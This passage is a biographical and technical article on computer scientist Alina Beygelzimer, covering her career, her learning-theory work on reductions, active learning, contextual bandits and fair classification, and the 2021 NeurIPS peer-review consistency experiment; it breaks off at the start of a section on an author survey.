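# Alina Beygelzimer: learning theory research and NeurIPS leadership

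## Career from Rochester to Yahoo

Alina Beygelzimer is a computer scientist at Yahoo Research in New York who works on the theory of machine learning. She was program co-chair in 2019 and program chair in 2021 of the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a leading annual machine learning conference. In 2021 NeurIPS introduced a checklist for authors, enlarged its ethics review, and tested how often two committees would agree about the same paper. Her career is of interest mainly because she combined theoretical research, in which guarantees follow from stated assumptions, with helping to set the conference's rules and measure how consistently it chose papers.

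A machine learning program works out a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. A rule that assigns each example to one of a set of classes is called a classifier, such as an email filter that separates spam from other messages. Learning theory is the mathematical study of what such programs can learn, how much data and computation they need, and what can be guaranteed about the results. A learning theorist might prove that after a certain number of labelled messages, the filter's error rate will be at most one percentage point higher than that of the best filter of its kind. The result holds for any data that meet the proof's assumptions, but the proof cannot establish whether a person's actual mailbox meets them.

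Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, so acceptance at NeurIPS (called NIPS until 2018) counts for about as much as acceptance by a good journal does in other sciences. Authors submit complete papers by a deadline, and several researchers review and score each one. An area chair, a more senior member of the committee, oversees the reviews of a set of papers and recommends accepting or rejecting each. The program chairs run the selection and make the final decisions, while a general chair oversees the whole conference.

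### From complexity theory to IBM

Before moving into machine learning, Beygelzimer worked on complexity theory at the University of Rochester. Complexity theory studies how much time, memory or parallel hardware any program needs to solve a given problem. The earliest paper in her publication list, from 1999, is about one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert. She wrote it with the complexity theorist Lane Hemaspaandra, Christopher Homan and Jörg Rothe.

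She then worked with Mitsunori Ogihara, another Rochester theorist, on enumerability. An algorithm enumerates a function if it produces a short list of candidates that is sure to contain the correct value, without identifying which one it is. Their paper *The Enumerability of P Collapses P to NC* (2004) concerns two classes of problems: P, which an ordinary computer can solve in reasonable time, and NC, which many processors can solve very fast by working in parallel. It proves that if the two classes differ, as most researchers believe, no fast parallel algorithm can produce even such a list for the hardest problems in P.

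Her doctoral thesis, *Alternative notions of approximation and space-bounded computations*, is dated April 2003. "Space" here means memory. The title probably refers to the work on lists of candidates, an unusual kind of approximation that narrows down the answer without coming numerically close to it.

Mitsunori Ogihara very likely supervised her thesis, though the evidence for this is thinner than for the degree itself. The University of Rochester's *History* includes her among the PhD graduates of 2003 but doesn't list advisers. The only source that directly lists her as Ogihara's graduate student is Academic Tree's *Mitsunori Ogihara*, a page in a user-edited genealogy of researchers. Their joint papers are consistent with this, as are the dates Ogihara gives in *Mitsunori Ogihara's Page*, where he writes that he taught at Rochester from 1994 to 2007 and chaired the department from 1999.

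From Rochester she went to IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center in New York State. Her published biographies do not give the year. She had papers with Sheng Ma in 2001 and Irina Rish in 2002, both of whom were at the Watson center by 2005, but she could have written them as a student during an internship or a visit, so the papers do not show when she joined.

Her early work there with Rish was about finding faults in computer networks. Operators of large systems send out probes, which are small test transactions such as a ping or a request for a web page, and infer from the failures which component has broken. At the time they usually chose the probes in advance and ran them all every 5 to 15 minutes. Rish, Brodie and colleagues (2005), in *Adaptive Diagnosis in Distributed Systems*, proposed to keep only a few probes running, just enough that any fault would make at least one of them fail,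 and to pick each further probe in the light of the results so far. If $X$ is the unknown state of the system, the next probe $T_k$ is the one that maximizes

$$I(X; T_k \mid T_1, \ldots, T_{k-1}),$$

the amount by which its outcome should reduce the remaining uncertainty about $X$.

Their example system has a web server, an application server and a database server behind one router, with seven probes available. One probe opens a web page that calls an application that queries the database, so it fails if anything is broken. If it fails but a second probe that calls the application directly succeeds, the router, the application and the database must be working, and the fault is in the web server. A third probe, a ping to that machine, shows whether the machine is down or only its web software, so the other four probes are unnecessary.

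In most of the real applications the group tried, choosing probes this way reduced the number needed by 60% to 75% compared with planning them in advance. Planning in advance is a fairly weak baseline, but it was the method people used. The group also proved that finding the smallest sufficient set of probes is NP-hard, which means roughly that nobody knows an efficient method that always finds it. Beygelzimer is the fifth of seven authors, and the text does not separate her contribution from the others'.

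The hardness proof uses a reduction, a standard technique in complexity theory. It rewrites any instance of one hard problem, choosing probes that detect a fault, as an instance of another, choosing probes that locate it. A fast method for the second problem would therefore give a fast method for the first, so the second is hard too. Beygelzimer's best-known line of work in machine learning uses reductions to solve problems instead, by turning a method for a simple learning problem into a method for a complicated one.

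### John Langford and other co-authors

She developed that idea with John Langford, a machine learning researcher who became by far her most frequent co-author. Their first joint paper listed in dblp, a public database of computer science publications, is *Reductions Between Classification Tasks* (2004), written with Varsha Dani and Thomas Hayes. They posted it in a series of reports on computational complexity, which suggests that her work in that field led directly to machine learning. Langford co-wrote 21 of the 46 conference and journal items in her dblp entry, the latest from 2019. Rish, her next most frequent co-author, co-wrote eight.

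Langford and Beygelzimer both worked at IBM and Yahoo, but the available sources do not show them at either company at the same time. In 2006, when they published *Cover Trees for Nearest Neighbor* with Kakade, he was at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago and she was at IBM. An older author biography at The Portobello Bookshop describes him as a senior researcher at Yahoo Research who had earlier worked at the Toyota institute and at IBM's Watson center. By February 2015 he had moved to Microsoft Research and she was at Yahoo. A July 2024 copy of a Microsoft project page gives his title as Partner Researcher Manager.

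The two also taught together. Beygelzimer's VideoLectures page, *Alina Beygelzimer*, has recordings of two of their tutorials, each more than two hours long. The page dates from her IBM years and lists her as a research staff member. One tutorial, dated 2009, covers reductions and has Bianca Zadrozny as a third speaker. The other, dated 2010, covers learning through exploration, where a program has to try actions to find out how good they are.

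Nina Balcan worked with Beygelzimer and Langford on active learning, in which the program chooses which examples people label. Daniel Hsu joined later papers on the same subject. Robert Schapire, a founder of the technique called boosting, co-wrote a prize-winning 2011 paper on exploration with her. Hanna Wallach wrote with her on fair classification in 2018 and was general chair of NeurIPS a year later.

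The move to Yahoo is as hard to date as the move to IBM. An undated biography at MLconf, a series of industry conferences, lists the two employers in order but gives no years. Beygelzimer was at Yahoo Labs by February 2015, according to the title pages of two papers from that month. *Learning Reductions that Really Work* (Beygelzimer, Daumé and colleagues, 2015) surveyed a decade of work on reductions, and *Optimal and Adaptive Algorithms for Online Boosting* (Beygelzimer, Kale and Luo, 2015) gives the office as New York. The Rochester department's list of graduates still placed her at IBM in February 2018, but that entry is almost certainly out of date, since an author's own address on a paper is much better evidence than an alumni list.

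### Conference roles

In June 2019, Beygelzimer was program co-chair of the Conference on Learning Theory, her field's specialist meeting, a role Hsu also lists among his service in *Daniel Hsu*. That December, she was one of three program co-chairs of NeurIPS under Hugo Larochelle, according to the conference booklet (NeurIPS, 2019). NeurIPS's *Organizers* lists her as program chair for 2021, with three co-chairs.

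| Conference | Her role | Program chairs she served with | General chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on Learning Theory, June 2019, Phoenix | Program co-chair | Daniel Hsu | |
| NeurIPS, December 2019, Vancouver | Program co-chair | Hugo Larochelle (program chair), Florence d'Alché-Buc, Emily Fox | Hanna Wallach |
| NeurIPS, December 2021, online | Program chair | Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, Yann Dauphin, Percy Liang | Marc'Aurelio Ranzato |

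Beygelzimer held her earlier NeurIPS post in 2019, the year of the conference's reproducibility program, which aimed to make published results easier to check. She co-authored the report on the program, so she already had experience with an attempt to change what authors do before the 2021 rules.

Beygelzimer shared all of this work with others. The 2019 committee had two reproducibility chairs, Joelle Pineau and Koustuv Sinha, and the 2021 committee had two ethics review chairs, Samy Bengio and Deborah Raji. The report on the 2021 experiment lists all four program chairs as authors. She fairly deserves some credit for these decisions, but a joint report does not show which ones she proposed or whether she argued against any.

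### Awards and present position

Three of her papers have won prizes. At IBM she received the Pat Goldberg award, the company's internal prize for published research, for work on nearest neighbor search, which finds the stored item most similar to a new one. Modha (2010), in *IBM's Pat Goldberg Memorial Best Paper Award*, writes that IBM researchers worldwide entered more than 145 papers from 2009 and that his own was one of several winners. Her biography does not name the winning paper, but it is presumably the one on cover trees, the only title in her publication list about nearest neighbors.

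The second prize was a notable paper award at the 2011 International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Statistics (AISTATS), for her paper with Schapire, Langford, Lihong Li and Lev Reyzin on contextual bandits. In this problem, a learner sees a situation, picks one action and observes only that action's result.

The third is the best known. In 2015 her paper on online boosting with Satyen Kale and Haipeng Luo won a best paper award at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences along with NeurIPS. Boosting combines many rules that are each only slightly better than guessing into one accurate rule, and the online version does so as examples arrive one at a time. According to Princeton University's *Best Paper Award at ICML for Haipeng Luo* (2015), it was one of two winners that year. Luo was then Schapire's doctoral student.

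A copy of Beygelzimer's home page from 7 December 2025 lists her as a Principal Research Scientist at Yahoo Research in New York. Her MLconf biography gives a lower position, Senior Research Scientist. The home page also links to old teaching notes for a course at Columbia University.

An August 2026 copy of NeurIPS's *Neural Information Processing Systems Foundation Board 2026* (2026) lists her on neither the board nor the larger advisory board. Larochelle and Ranzato, with whom she ran the 2019 and 2021 conferences, are on the board, and Wallach is on the advisory board.

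The latest item under her name at dblp is the 2023 report on the consistency experiment. The database last updated her record in September 2024, so it does not cover anything she has written since.

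## Theory: from classification to fairness

Most of Beygelzimer's theoretical papers reduce a hard learning problem to one that ordinary software can handle, and prove a limit on how much accuracy the conversion can lose. She and various co-authors used this approach to choose among many classes, to learn from incomplete feedback, and to train classifiers under fairness constraints. Two well-known papers fit the approach less closely. *Cover Trees for Nearest Neighbor* (2006) describes how to arrange stored data so that a search need not check every item. The 2015 paper on online boosting follows the approach loosely, since boosting reduces the search for an accurate rule to a series of searches for weak ones.

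### Many classes from yes-or-no questions

Suppose a program must sort animal photographs into eight species, but the available software learns only yes-or-no rules. The usual solution, one-against-all, trains eight classifiers, one to detect each species. The program picks the species whose classifier outputs yes. If several do, it picks one of them at random, and if none does, it picks at random from all eight.

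In their 2015 survey of reductions, Beygelzimer and colleagues give an error bound for this method. If the binary classifiers are wrong a fraction $\epsilon$ of the time on average, the choice among $k$ classes is wrong at most $(k-1)\epsilon$ of the time. With 8 species and a binary error of 1%, the bound is 7%. In the worst case, the classifier for the true species wrongly outputs no and the other seven are right. Only one output in eight is wrong (12.5%), but because all eight are no, the program picks a species at random and is wrong 87.5% of the time, seven times the binary error. A false yes does less damage, because the program then picks between two species and is wrong half the time. Biasing the classifiers slightly toward yes therefore lowers the bound to roughly $\frac{k}{2}\epsilon$, or 4% in this example.

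Error bounds are not much use on noisy data. If the photographs are so blurred that even the best possible classifiers average 10% error, the improved bound allows 40%, which doesn't show whether the program is doing as well as it could with those photographs. Regret leaves out the unavoidable error by subtracting the lowest error rate any rule could reach on the same problem from the rule's own error rate. A reduction is consistent if zero regret on the small problems always gives zero regret on the large one.

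One-against-all is inconsistent. For example, a photograph might show species A with probability 40%, and B or C with probability 30% each. The best binary classifiers answer no for all three, since each species is more likely absent than present. The program then guesses at random and is wrong two-thirds of the time, although choosing A would be wrong only 60% of the time. Training the classifiers to estimate probabilities fixes this, but the resulting bound on multiclass regret is $\sqrt{2kr}$, where $k$ is the number of classes and $r$ is the average squared-error regret of the estimates. With 8 classes, an average regret of 1% gives a bound of 40%.

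Beygelzimer, Langford and Ravikumar (2009), in *Error-Correcting Tournaments*, removed the square root. Their basic method, the filter tree, is a knockout tournament among the classes. With eight species, there are four matches, then two, then a final. In each match, a binary classifier predicts which of two species is more likely. The key is that a later match is trained only on photographs whose true species won its earlier matches. In the example above, B might beat C and then meet A. The photographs of C have dropped out, so A correctly wins by 40 to 30. A simpler tree that first separated A from the other two would choose the pair, which has 60% between them, and end with a species that is right only 30% of the time.

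The filter tree's regret is at most the number of rounds times the average binary regret. With 8 classes and an average binary regret of 1%, that bound is 3%. The tree also uses only three classifiers per photograph, instead of the eight that one-against-all needs. But the number of rounds grows with the number of classes, $k$, and so does the bound. The full error-correcting tournament therefore runs about $4 \ln k$ knockouts side by side, so that one wrong result cannot eliminate a species, and then holds a weighted final among the winners. Its regret is at most 5.5 times the binary regret, regardless of the number of classes.

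| Method, 8 classes | What is 1% | Guarantee for the final choice |
|---|---|---|
| One-against-all | Binary error | At most 7% error |
| One-against-all, readier to answer yes | Binary error | At most about 4% error |
| One-against-all with estimated probabilities | Squared-error regret | At most 40% regret |
| Filter tree | Binary regret | At most 3% regret |
| Error-correcting tournament | Binary regret | At most 5.5% regret |

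The error figures and the regret figures are not comparable, because a method with 3% regret can still have a high error rate if the data is noisy. For 8 classes, the plain knockout has the better guarantee of the two tournaments. The elaborate version has the better guarantee from 33 classes up, where a knockout needs at least six rounds. With 1,000 classes, the regret bound is 10% for the knockout and 5.5% for the elaborate version. The same paper proves that no deterministic reduction that weights all examples equally can guarantee a factor below 2, so there is not much left to gain.

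All these bounds take the binary regret as given, but a reduction can create questions that the software is bad at answering. In a simple example from the 2015 survey, the only measurement is size, the three species are small, medium and large, and the software can learn only a single cut-off. It can separate small from the rest, but no single cut-off can separate medium from the rest. Regret is measured against the best of all possible rules, so here it is large, and the bound holds but guarantees very little. How often this happens is an empirical question. In tests on public data sets, the filter tree did better than the simpler tree of the same speed.

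### Learning from partial feedback

Labels often cost money, because a person has to supply each one. An active learner therefore requests only some of them, and the danger is that it picks only doubtful cases and learns from a skewed sample. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, corrected the skew by letting chance make the final decision. If the program requests the label of a certain kind of email with probability 0.25, it counts each label it gets four times. Out of 400 such messages it sees about 100 labels, which again stand for 400. Its estimate of how badly a rule $h$ performs is

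$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t \in R} \frac{\ell_t(h)}{p_t}.$$

Here $T$ is the number of messages so far, $R$ is the set of messages whose labels the program requested, $p_t$ is the probability of requesting the label of message $t$, and $\ell_t(h)$ is the penalty for the rule's prediction on that message. The estimate is unbiased because a message enters the sum with probability $p_t$ and then counts $1/p_t$ times, so on average it counts once.

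If the request probability never falls below some minimum $p_{\min}$, the program eventually finds the best rule in its set, however noisy the labels are. Some earlier active methods could settle permanently on a worse rule. The proof assumes that the messages all come from one unchanging source. Counting some labels many times increases variance, because a misleading label can then have a larger effect. In the worst case the method needs $2/p_{\min}^2$ times as many labels as ordinary learning, which is 32 times for a minimum of 0.25. A more careful version keeps every rule that still looks good and sets the request probability to the amount by which those rules disagree. It needs no minimum and requests no labels when the rules agree.

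In practice the method did far better than the worst case. On handwritten 3s and 5s, it used fewer than a third of the labels and performed about as well as a learner trained on all of them. On five standard data sets, a simpler version used between 40% and 82% of the labels. The authors reported no sacrifice in performance, which slightly overstates the result, since the error on letter recognition rose from 13.0% to 13.8%.

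Noise limits how many labels active learning can save. If the best rule is wrong a fraction $\eta$ of the time, an active learner needs on the order of $\eta T$ labels to match what ordinary learning gets from $T$. In *Interactive Machine Learning*, Zhu (2023) later avoided this limit by letting the learner abstain on uncertain cases for a small penalty.

Website data has a different kind of gap, which Beygelzimer and Langford (2010) illustrate in *ICML and KDD 2010 Tutorial on Learning Through Exploration* with the example of choosing an advertisement. A click on one ad gives no information about how another would have done. In *Learning through exploration*, a talk about several core problems at Yahoo, Beygelzimer (2015) said that "if a choice is not explored, we can't optimize for it." A site that always shows the article it currently rates highest may never find a better one.

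This is the contextual bandit problem. In each of $T$ rounds the program uses a context, such as what it knows about the visitor, to pick one of $K$ actions, whose rewards lie between 0 and 1. It also has $N$ policies, which are fixed rules for choosing actions from contexts, and it tries to do nearly as well as the best of them. Beygelzimer, Langford and colleagues (2011), in *Contextual Bandit Algorithms with Supervised Learning Guarantees*, proposed an algorithm called Exp4.P:

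1. Give every policy a weight of 1.
2. In each round, ask every policy for its recommendation, and turn the weighted votes into a probability for each action.
3. Adjust the probabilities so that every action has at least a small chance, $\sqrt{\ln N/(KT)}$.
4. Draw an action at random and observe its reward.
5. Divide that reward by the probability of the action, and put down zero for all the others.
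6. Raise the weight of each policy according to its estimated reward, with a small bonus for recommending actions that the program seldom tries.

Step 5 is importance weighting again. The bonus in step 6 is new compared with the earlier algorithm Exp4. Estimates for rare actions are the least reliable, and the bonus keeps bad luck from burying a good policy. Exp4 had a similar guarantee for its average over many runs, but a single run could go much worse. For Exp4.P, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

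$$G_{\text{Exp4.P}} \ge G_{\max} - 6\sqrt{KT\ln(N/\delta)},$$

where $G_{\text{Exp4.P}}$ is the algorithm's total reward, $G_{\max}$ is the total for the best single policy, and $\delta$ is the chance of failure that the user accepts. The theorem requires that one of the policies choose at random and that $\ln(N/\delta)$ be no larger than $KT$. It does not require rewards to follow any stable pattern. Regret per round halves whenever the number of rounds quadruples.

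The guarantee is relative to the $N$ policies, so if all of them are poor, the algorithm may be poor too. The bound can also be loose. The group tested Exp4.P on records of 41 million visits to Yahoo's front page in May 2009, with about 21 candidate articles at a time and one policy for every way of assigning articles to five groups of users. With those numbers and $\delta = 0.01$, the bound allows a loss of about 780,000 clicks, or 1.9 per 100 visits. Yahoo did not publish its click rate, but a loss of that size could well be a large part of it, so the measured results are more informative than the bound.

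| Algorithm | Clicks while learning | Clicks with the learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Exp4.P | 5% above random choice | 65% above |
| Exp4 | 10% above | 53% above |
| Mostly the current favorite, sometimes a random article | 38% above | 43% above |

Exploration lowered Exp4.P's click rate during learning but raised it afterwards. If these rates stayed fixed, Exp4.P would collect more clicks overall than the greedy method as long as less than about 40% of visitors were in the learning group. The test used logged visits in which Yahoo had chosen articles at random, so the researchers could estimate how well each algorithm would have done without running it on users. In her 2015 talk, Beygelzimer recommended reusing production data this way because it is much faster than trying each idea on live visitors.

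Exp4.P keeps a separate weight for every policy, which is impractical for very large sets of policies unless they have a convenient structure, as they did in the Yahoo test. Later methods avoid keeping these weights by calling an ordinary classification learner. Large numbers of actions were another obstacle. Zhu's algorithms have guarantees that do not depend on the number of actions, and they worked on data sets with millions of actions.

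### Fairness as a set of prices

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, applied the same plan to a problem with a social side. Let $X$ be what a lender knows about an applicant, $A$ the applicant's group, such as race or sex, $Y$ whether the applicant would repay (1) or not (0), and $h(X)$ the classifier's decision to approve (1) or refuse (0). Demographic parity requires equal approval rates:

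$$P[h(X)=1 \mid A=a] = P[h(X)=1] \quad \text{for every group } a.$$

Equalized odds requires equal rates among people with the same true outcome:

$$P[h(X)=1 \mid A=a, Y=y] = P[h(X)=1 \mid Y=y] \quad \text{for every } a \text{ and } y.$$

Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 60 in the first group and 40 in the second would repay. A perfect classifier approves exactly those people, which satisfies equalized odds but violates demographic parity. To approve 50 in each group, the lender must refuse at least ten people in the first group who would repay and approve at least ten in the second who would not. Demographic parity also has a loophole, since a lender could choose carefully in one group and at random in the other, as long as the approval rates match.

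The method finds the most accurate classifier that meets the chosen definition, up to a tolerance. It needs only a standard learner that accepts a different cost for each possible mistake. It first trains that learner in the usual way, with every mistake costing 1. Then it measures how far each group's approval rate is from the overall rate, raises a price on the constraints that the classifier violates most, and converts the prices into new costs for the training examples. For demographic parity, approving a person from group $A$ costs an extra

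$$\frac{\lambda_A}{p_A} - \sum_{a} \lambda_a,$$

where $\lambda_a$ is the current price on group $a$, positive when the group's approval rate is too high, and $p_a$ is the group's share of the data. If two groups are equally large and their prices are 0.1 and 0, approvals cost 0.1 more in the first group and 0.1 less in the second. A classifier that can see the group would then approve applicants from the first if their chance of repaying is above 55%, and from the second if it is above 45%. The learner retrains under the new costs, the prices change again, and the loop stops when neither new prices nor retraining could make more than a small difference.

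The program keeps every classifier from the loop and picks one at random for each new applicant. Mixing helps because one classifier may slightly favor a group and another may slightly disfavor it, so together they meet a constraint that neither meets alone. Some people will find a random choice hard to accept in a lending decision. The paper also offers a way to search for a single classifier, but it is practical only with very few groups.

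For most common kinds of classifier, the gap between the error rate and the lowest achievable one shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. The remaining unfairness toward a group shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n_a}$, where $n_a$ is the number of examples from that group. The guarantee for a group with 100 examples is therefore about ten times looser than for one with 10,000, so it is weakest for small minorities, whom such rules often exist to protect. The proof assumes that future applicants resemble the training data and that the learner finds the best classifier for each set of costs, which real learners only approximate. The lender must know everyone's group during training, but not afterwards.

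The 2018 experiments used four data sets that were already standard: incomes in the US, reoffending among defendants scored by the risk tool COMPAS, bar exam results of law students, and occupations in a Dutch census. Each covered between 7,918 and 60,420 people, with sex or race as the protected attribute. The method generally matched or beat three older methods, which altered the training data or adjusted the predictions afterwards. On every data set except the Dutch census, nearly every method removed much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy.

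The method is still in use. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that Fairlearn, a popular free toolkit, began as an implementation of the 2018 paper. IBM's toolkit AIF360 wraps Fairlearn's code, as its *demo exponentiated gradient reduction* shows. Fairlearn's user guide *Mitigation* says that the same data can produce different predictions on different runs because of the random draw. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026) applies the method to predicting which patients will stay in treatment for opioid addiction.

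The 2018 method has had mixed results in recent comparisons. *Task-tailored Pre-processing* (2026) proposes correcting data before training, but reports that methods acting during training, including the 2018 one, reached better trade-offs between accuracy and fairness than its own. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) tested synthetic data made with random noise to protect privacy. The 2018 method was the only one acting during training that consistently improved fairness on these data, but correcting the data beforehand or the predictions afterwards achieved more, possibly because noisy synthetic records do not resemble real people closely enough for the method's guarantee to carry over.

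The original 2018 method handles two outcomes and, in practice, one definition of fairness at a time. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco, 2026) extended it to many classes and several definitions at once. The extended method outperformed six other approaches on ten data sets. Models that make predictions about a new table of data without training on it pose a harder problem for the 2018 method, because there is no training loop in which to change the costs. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) instead built fairness into the original training of such a model. Its fairness scores were 32% to 75% better than those of the strongest comparable model, and it lost 2% to 11% in accuracy.

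None of these methods determines which definition of fairness the lender should impose. With repayment rates of 60% and 40%, equalized odds leaves the gap in approvals and takes the repayment records as correct, even if past discrimination helped produce them. Demographic parity closes the gap by approving some people who will default and refusing some who would have repaid. Imposing every definition at once does not solve the problem. If the definitions contradict each other, the 2018 result guarantees nothing, and in the 2026 experiments with Fairlearn and AIF360, methods that reduced one measure of unfairness tended to increase another. If its assumptions hold, the theorem applies to whichever definition the lender picks, but the lender still has to justify that choice to the people it refuses.

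## Experiment and survey: how consistent is NeurIPS peer review?

In 2021, Beygelzimer and the other three NeurIPS program chairs measured how consistently the conference selects papers by having two committees review the same submissions. They also surveyed authors about their own papers. The experiment repeated one from 2014, when NeurIPS received about a fifth as many submissions, to find out whether growth had made the decisions less consistent.

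### The 2021 experiment

*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the experiment's design. The chairs picked 10% of submissions at random and assigned each two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers. They then copied each paper and randomly split these people between the two versions. The two area chairs reported to different senior area chairs, so nobody handled both versions. The committees did not know about the experiment. Authors learned of it just before the first reviews came out, and the chairs asked them to keep it secret and to answer each set of reviews independently.

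A paper got in if either committee recommended it, unless the other found a fatal flaw, such as an error in a major result that the authors could not easily fix. This rule let in 92 extra papers and raised the conference's acceptance rate from 24.6% to 25.6%. The experiment also added about 10% to the reviewing work.

When the first reviews went out, 882 duplicated papers were still in the running.

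| Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|
| Both committees accepted | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 203 |
| Both committees rejected | 462 |
| Authors withdrew after seeing the reviews | 118 |

The committees therefore disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. That may sound low, but two committees that each reject most papers will often agree by luck. One set of committees accepted 206 papers and the other 195, an average rate of 22.7%. If both had chosen at random at that rate, they would have disagreed on

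$$2 \times 0.227 \times 0.773 = 35.1\%$$

of the papers, where the 2 is there because either committee could be the one that accepts. The real committees disagreed about a third less often than that.

The committees made 401 acceptances in total, and in 203 of them (50.6%) the other committee rejected the paper. A rerun of the process would therefore have replaced about half of the accepted papers, compared with 77.3% if papers were chosen at random. Rejections were more stable, with the other committee accepting 14.9% of rejected papers.

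The 23.0% disagreement rate counts withdrawn papers as agreement. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) excludes them, which raises the rate to 26.6% (203 of 764 papers). Authors were most likely to withdraw when both versions were likely to be rejected, so the lower figure is probably closer to what two full sets of decisions would have shown. The 50.6% figure is the same either way because no committee accepted a withdrawn paper.

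Many of the disagreements were mild. Area chairs had marked decisions that they were willing to move up or down a level, and disagreement falls to 16.0% if those near misses count as agreement. The program chairs later showed area chairs and senior area chairs the other committee's reviews and asked for their opinion. In 48% of the answers, respondents considered the paper borderline, in 45% they stood by their own decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. The answers covered only 99 of the 203 papers. Some disagreements were more serious, though. Sometimes one committee had found an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work that the other had missed, and on 24 papers the two committees reached opposite decisions unanimously.

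The main weakness of the experiment is that authors did not treat the two versions equally. Some told the chairs that they would write a detailed response only for the higher-scoring version, and for 50 papers the authors commented on that version alone. Only two of those 50 were accepted, so complete neglect of one version can explain hardly any of the 203 splits. Milder favoritism is harder to rule out. Committees accepted 22.7% of the duplicated papers but 25.8% of the others. That gap is too large to attribute to chance, and half-hearted responses may explain it. If so, the experiment somewhat overstates how often two committees would disagree about a paper whose authors defended it equally well to both.

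### The 2014 experiment and Langford's reading of it

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, the program chairs in 2014, ran the original test and returned to the data in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They report that 166 papers went through both committees. Both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and the two disagreed on 43.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions to the conference | 1,678 | 9,122 |
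| Papers compared | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Acceptances that the other committee rejected | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

The program chairs first published the 2021 results that December on the conference blog, where they wrote that there was "no evidence" that the review process had become more or less noisy as the conference grew (NeurIPS, 2021). That wording is about right, since all the differences in the table are small enough to be chance. But the 2014 sample was small, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points on the disagreement rate, so a real rise of up to four points since 2014 would still fit the data. The comparison does rule out the idea that NeurIPS used to choose papers consistently and lost that ability as it grew.

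Cortes and Lawrence also tried to find out where the noise comes from. They modeled each review score as

$$y_{i,j} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{i,j},$$

where $f_i$ is the quality of paper $i$ as all reviewers see it, $b_j$ is reviewer $j$'s habit of scoring high or low, and $\epsilon_{i,j}$ is that reviewer's personal opinion of the paper. The estimated variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Once the scoring habits are out of the way, personal opinion therefore makes up half of the variation. In a simulation with three reviewers per paper and that much opinion, a second committee kept about 63% of the accepted papers. The real one kept about half, which is within the margin of error. So ordinary differences of opinion could explain most of the inconsistency, even if every reviewer did a careful job.

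Langford commented on the 2014 result in *The NIPS Experiment* (2015), an article for Communications of the ACM. He defined "arbitrariness" as the chance that a second review would reject a paper that the first had accepted. He estimated it at about 60%, compared with about 78% for random decisions, and concluded that the outcome was "mostly arbitrary."

His 60% is too high. It looks like the 26% disagreement divided by twice the conference's overall acceptance rate of 22%. The committees in the experiment accepted 26% of the duplicated papers, and using that rate instead gives 49%. His conclusion mostly holds, since 49% is still about two-thirds of the random level, and the 2021 figure is similar. The 2021 chairs also noted that their result was closer to random than to perfect agreement, but they put more weight on the borderline papers and still saw value in peer review. Choosing almost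 at random between two nearly equal papers does little harm to the conference, although it can matter a lot to a student who needs the publication.

Neither Langford nor the 2014 chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, thought a conference should aim for perfect consistency. Langford pointed out that a conference could achieve it by accepting every paper whose file has a digital fingerprint ending in two zeros. Cortes and Lawrence gave the example of two committees that would agree because both choose papers by the number of references.

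They used later citations as a rough check of the decisions' quality. Among 414 accepted papers, review scores had essentially no correlation with citations (0.05). Among rejected papers they could trace to another outlet, higher scores went with more citations. They concluded that the 2014 process was good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. Citations are a crude measure of merit, and accepted papers all have fairly high scores, which makes a correlation harder to find. Still, the result fits Langford's guess that a mostly arbitrary process might reliably reject the worst fifth of submissions.

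### Selectivity

The 2021 chairs warned that accepting a smaller share of papers would make the selection more arbitrary. They used the area chairs' marks on borderline papers to estimate what would have happened at other acceptance rates.

| Papers accepted | Acceptance rate | Rejected by the other committee | Same, if chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those picked for talks or as "spotlights" | 3.1% | 89% | 97% |
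| All except borderline acceptances | 16.0% | 63% | 84% |
| Actual recommendations | 22.7% | 51% | 77% |
| Borderline rejections as well | 34.4% | 43% | 66% |

Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because two short random lists overlap less than two long ones. But the committees' advantage over chance also shrank, from 35% at the actual acceptance rate to 25% at the stricter one and 8% for the talks and spotlights. Accepting more papers would have left it at 35%.

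The top row probably exaggerates the effect, since the chairs choose talks partly for their broad appeal. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) notes that if reviewers' average scores alone had decided the talks and spotlights in 2021, the two committees' lists would have overlapped by about a quarter instead of a tenth.

Arbuzov and colleagues also built a simulation of reviewing, calibrated to both NeurIPS experiments. In the simulation, 63% of the papers that belong in the top quarter get in when the conference accepts a quarter of submissions, compared with 51% of those that belong in the top tenth when it accepts a tenth. This supports the chairs' warning but is not independent evidence for it, because the simulation's noise levels come from the same experiments.

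The simulation also suggests that the problem comes more from how conferences rank papers than from selectivity itself. Arbuzov and colleagues propose a system in which twenty people who submitted other papers rank short summaries of each paper, and only the best-ranked papers get full reviews. Under this system, the figure drops only from 81% to 75%, and the whole process takes 3.4 hours of expert time per submission instead of 6. The size of the gain is a guess, because nobody has yet measured how well people can judge a paper from such a summary, but the gain persisted in the simulation when the rankings were three times as noisy as a full review.

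### What authors thought of their own papers

Two committees can disagree because reviewers are rushed or lack expertise, or because there is no agreed ranking of the papers. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, but the survey helps because the people who knew the papers best answered similar questions.

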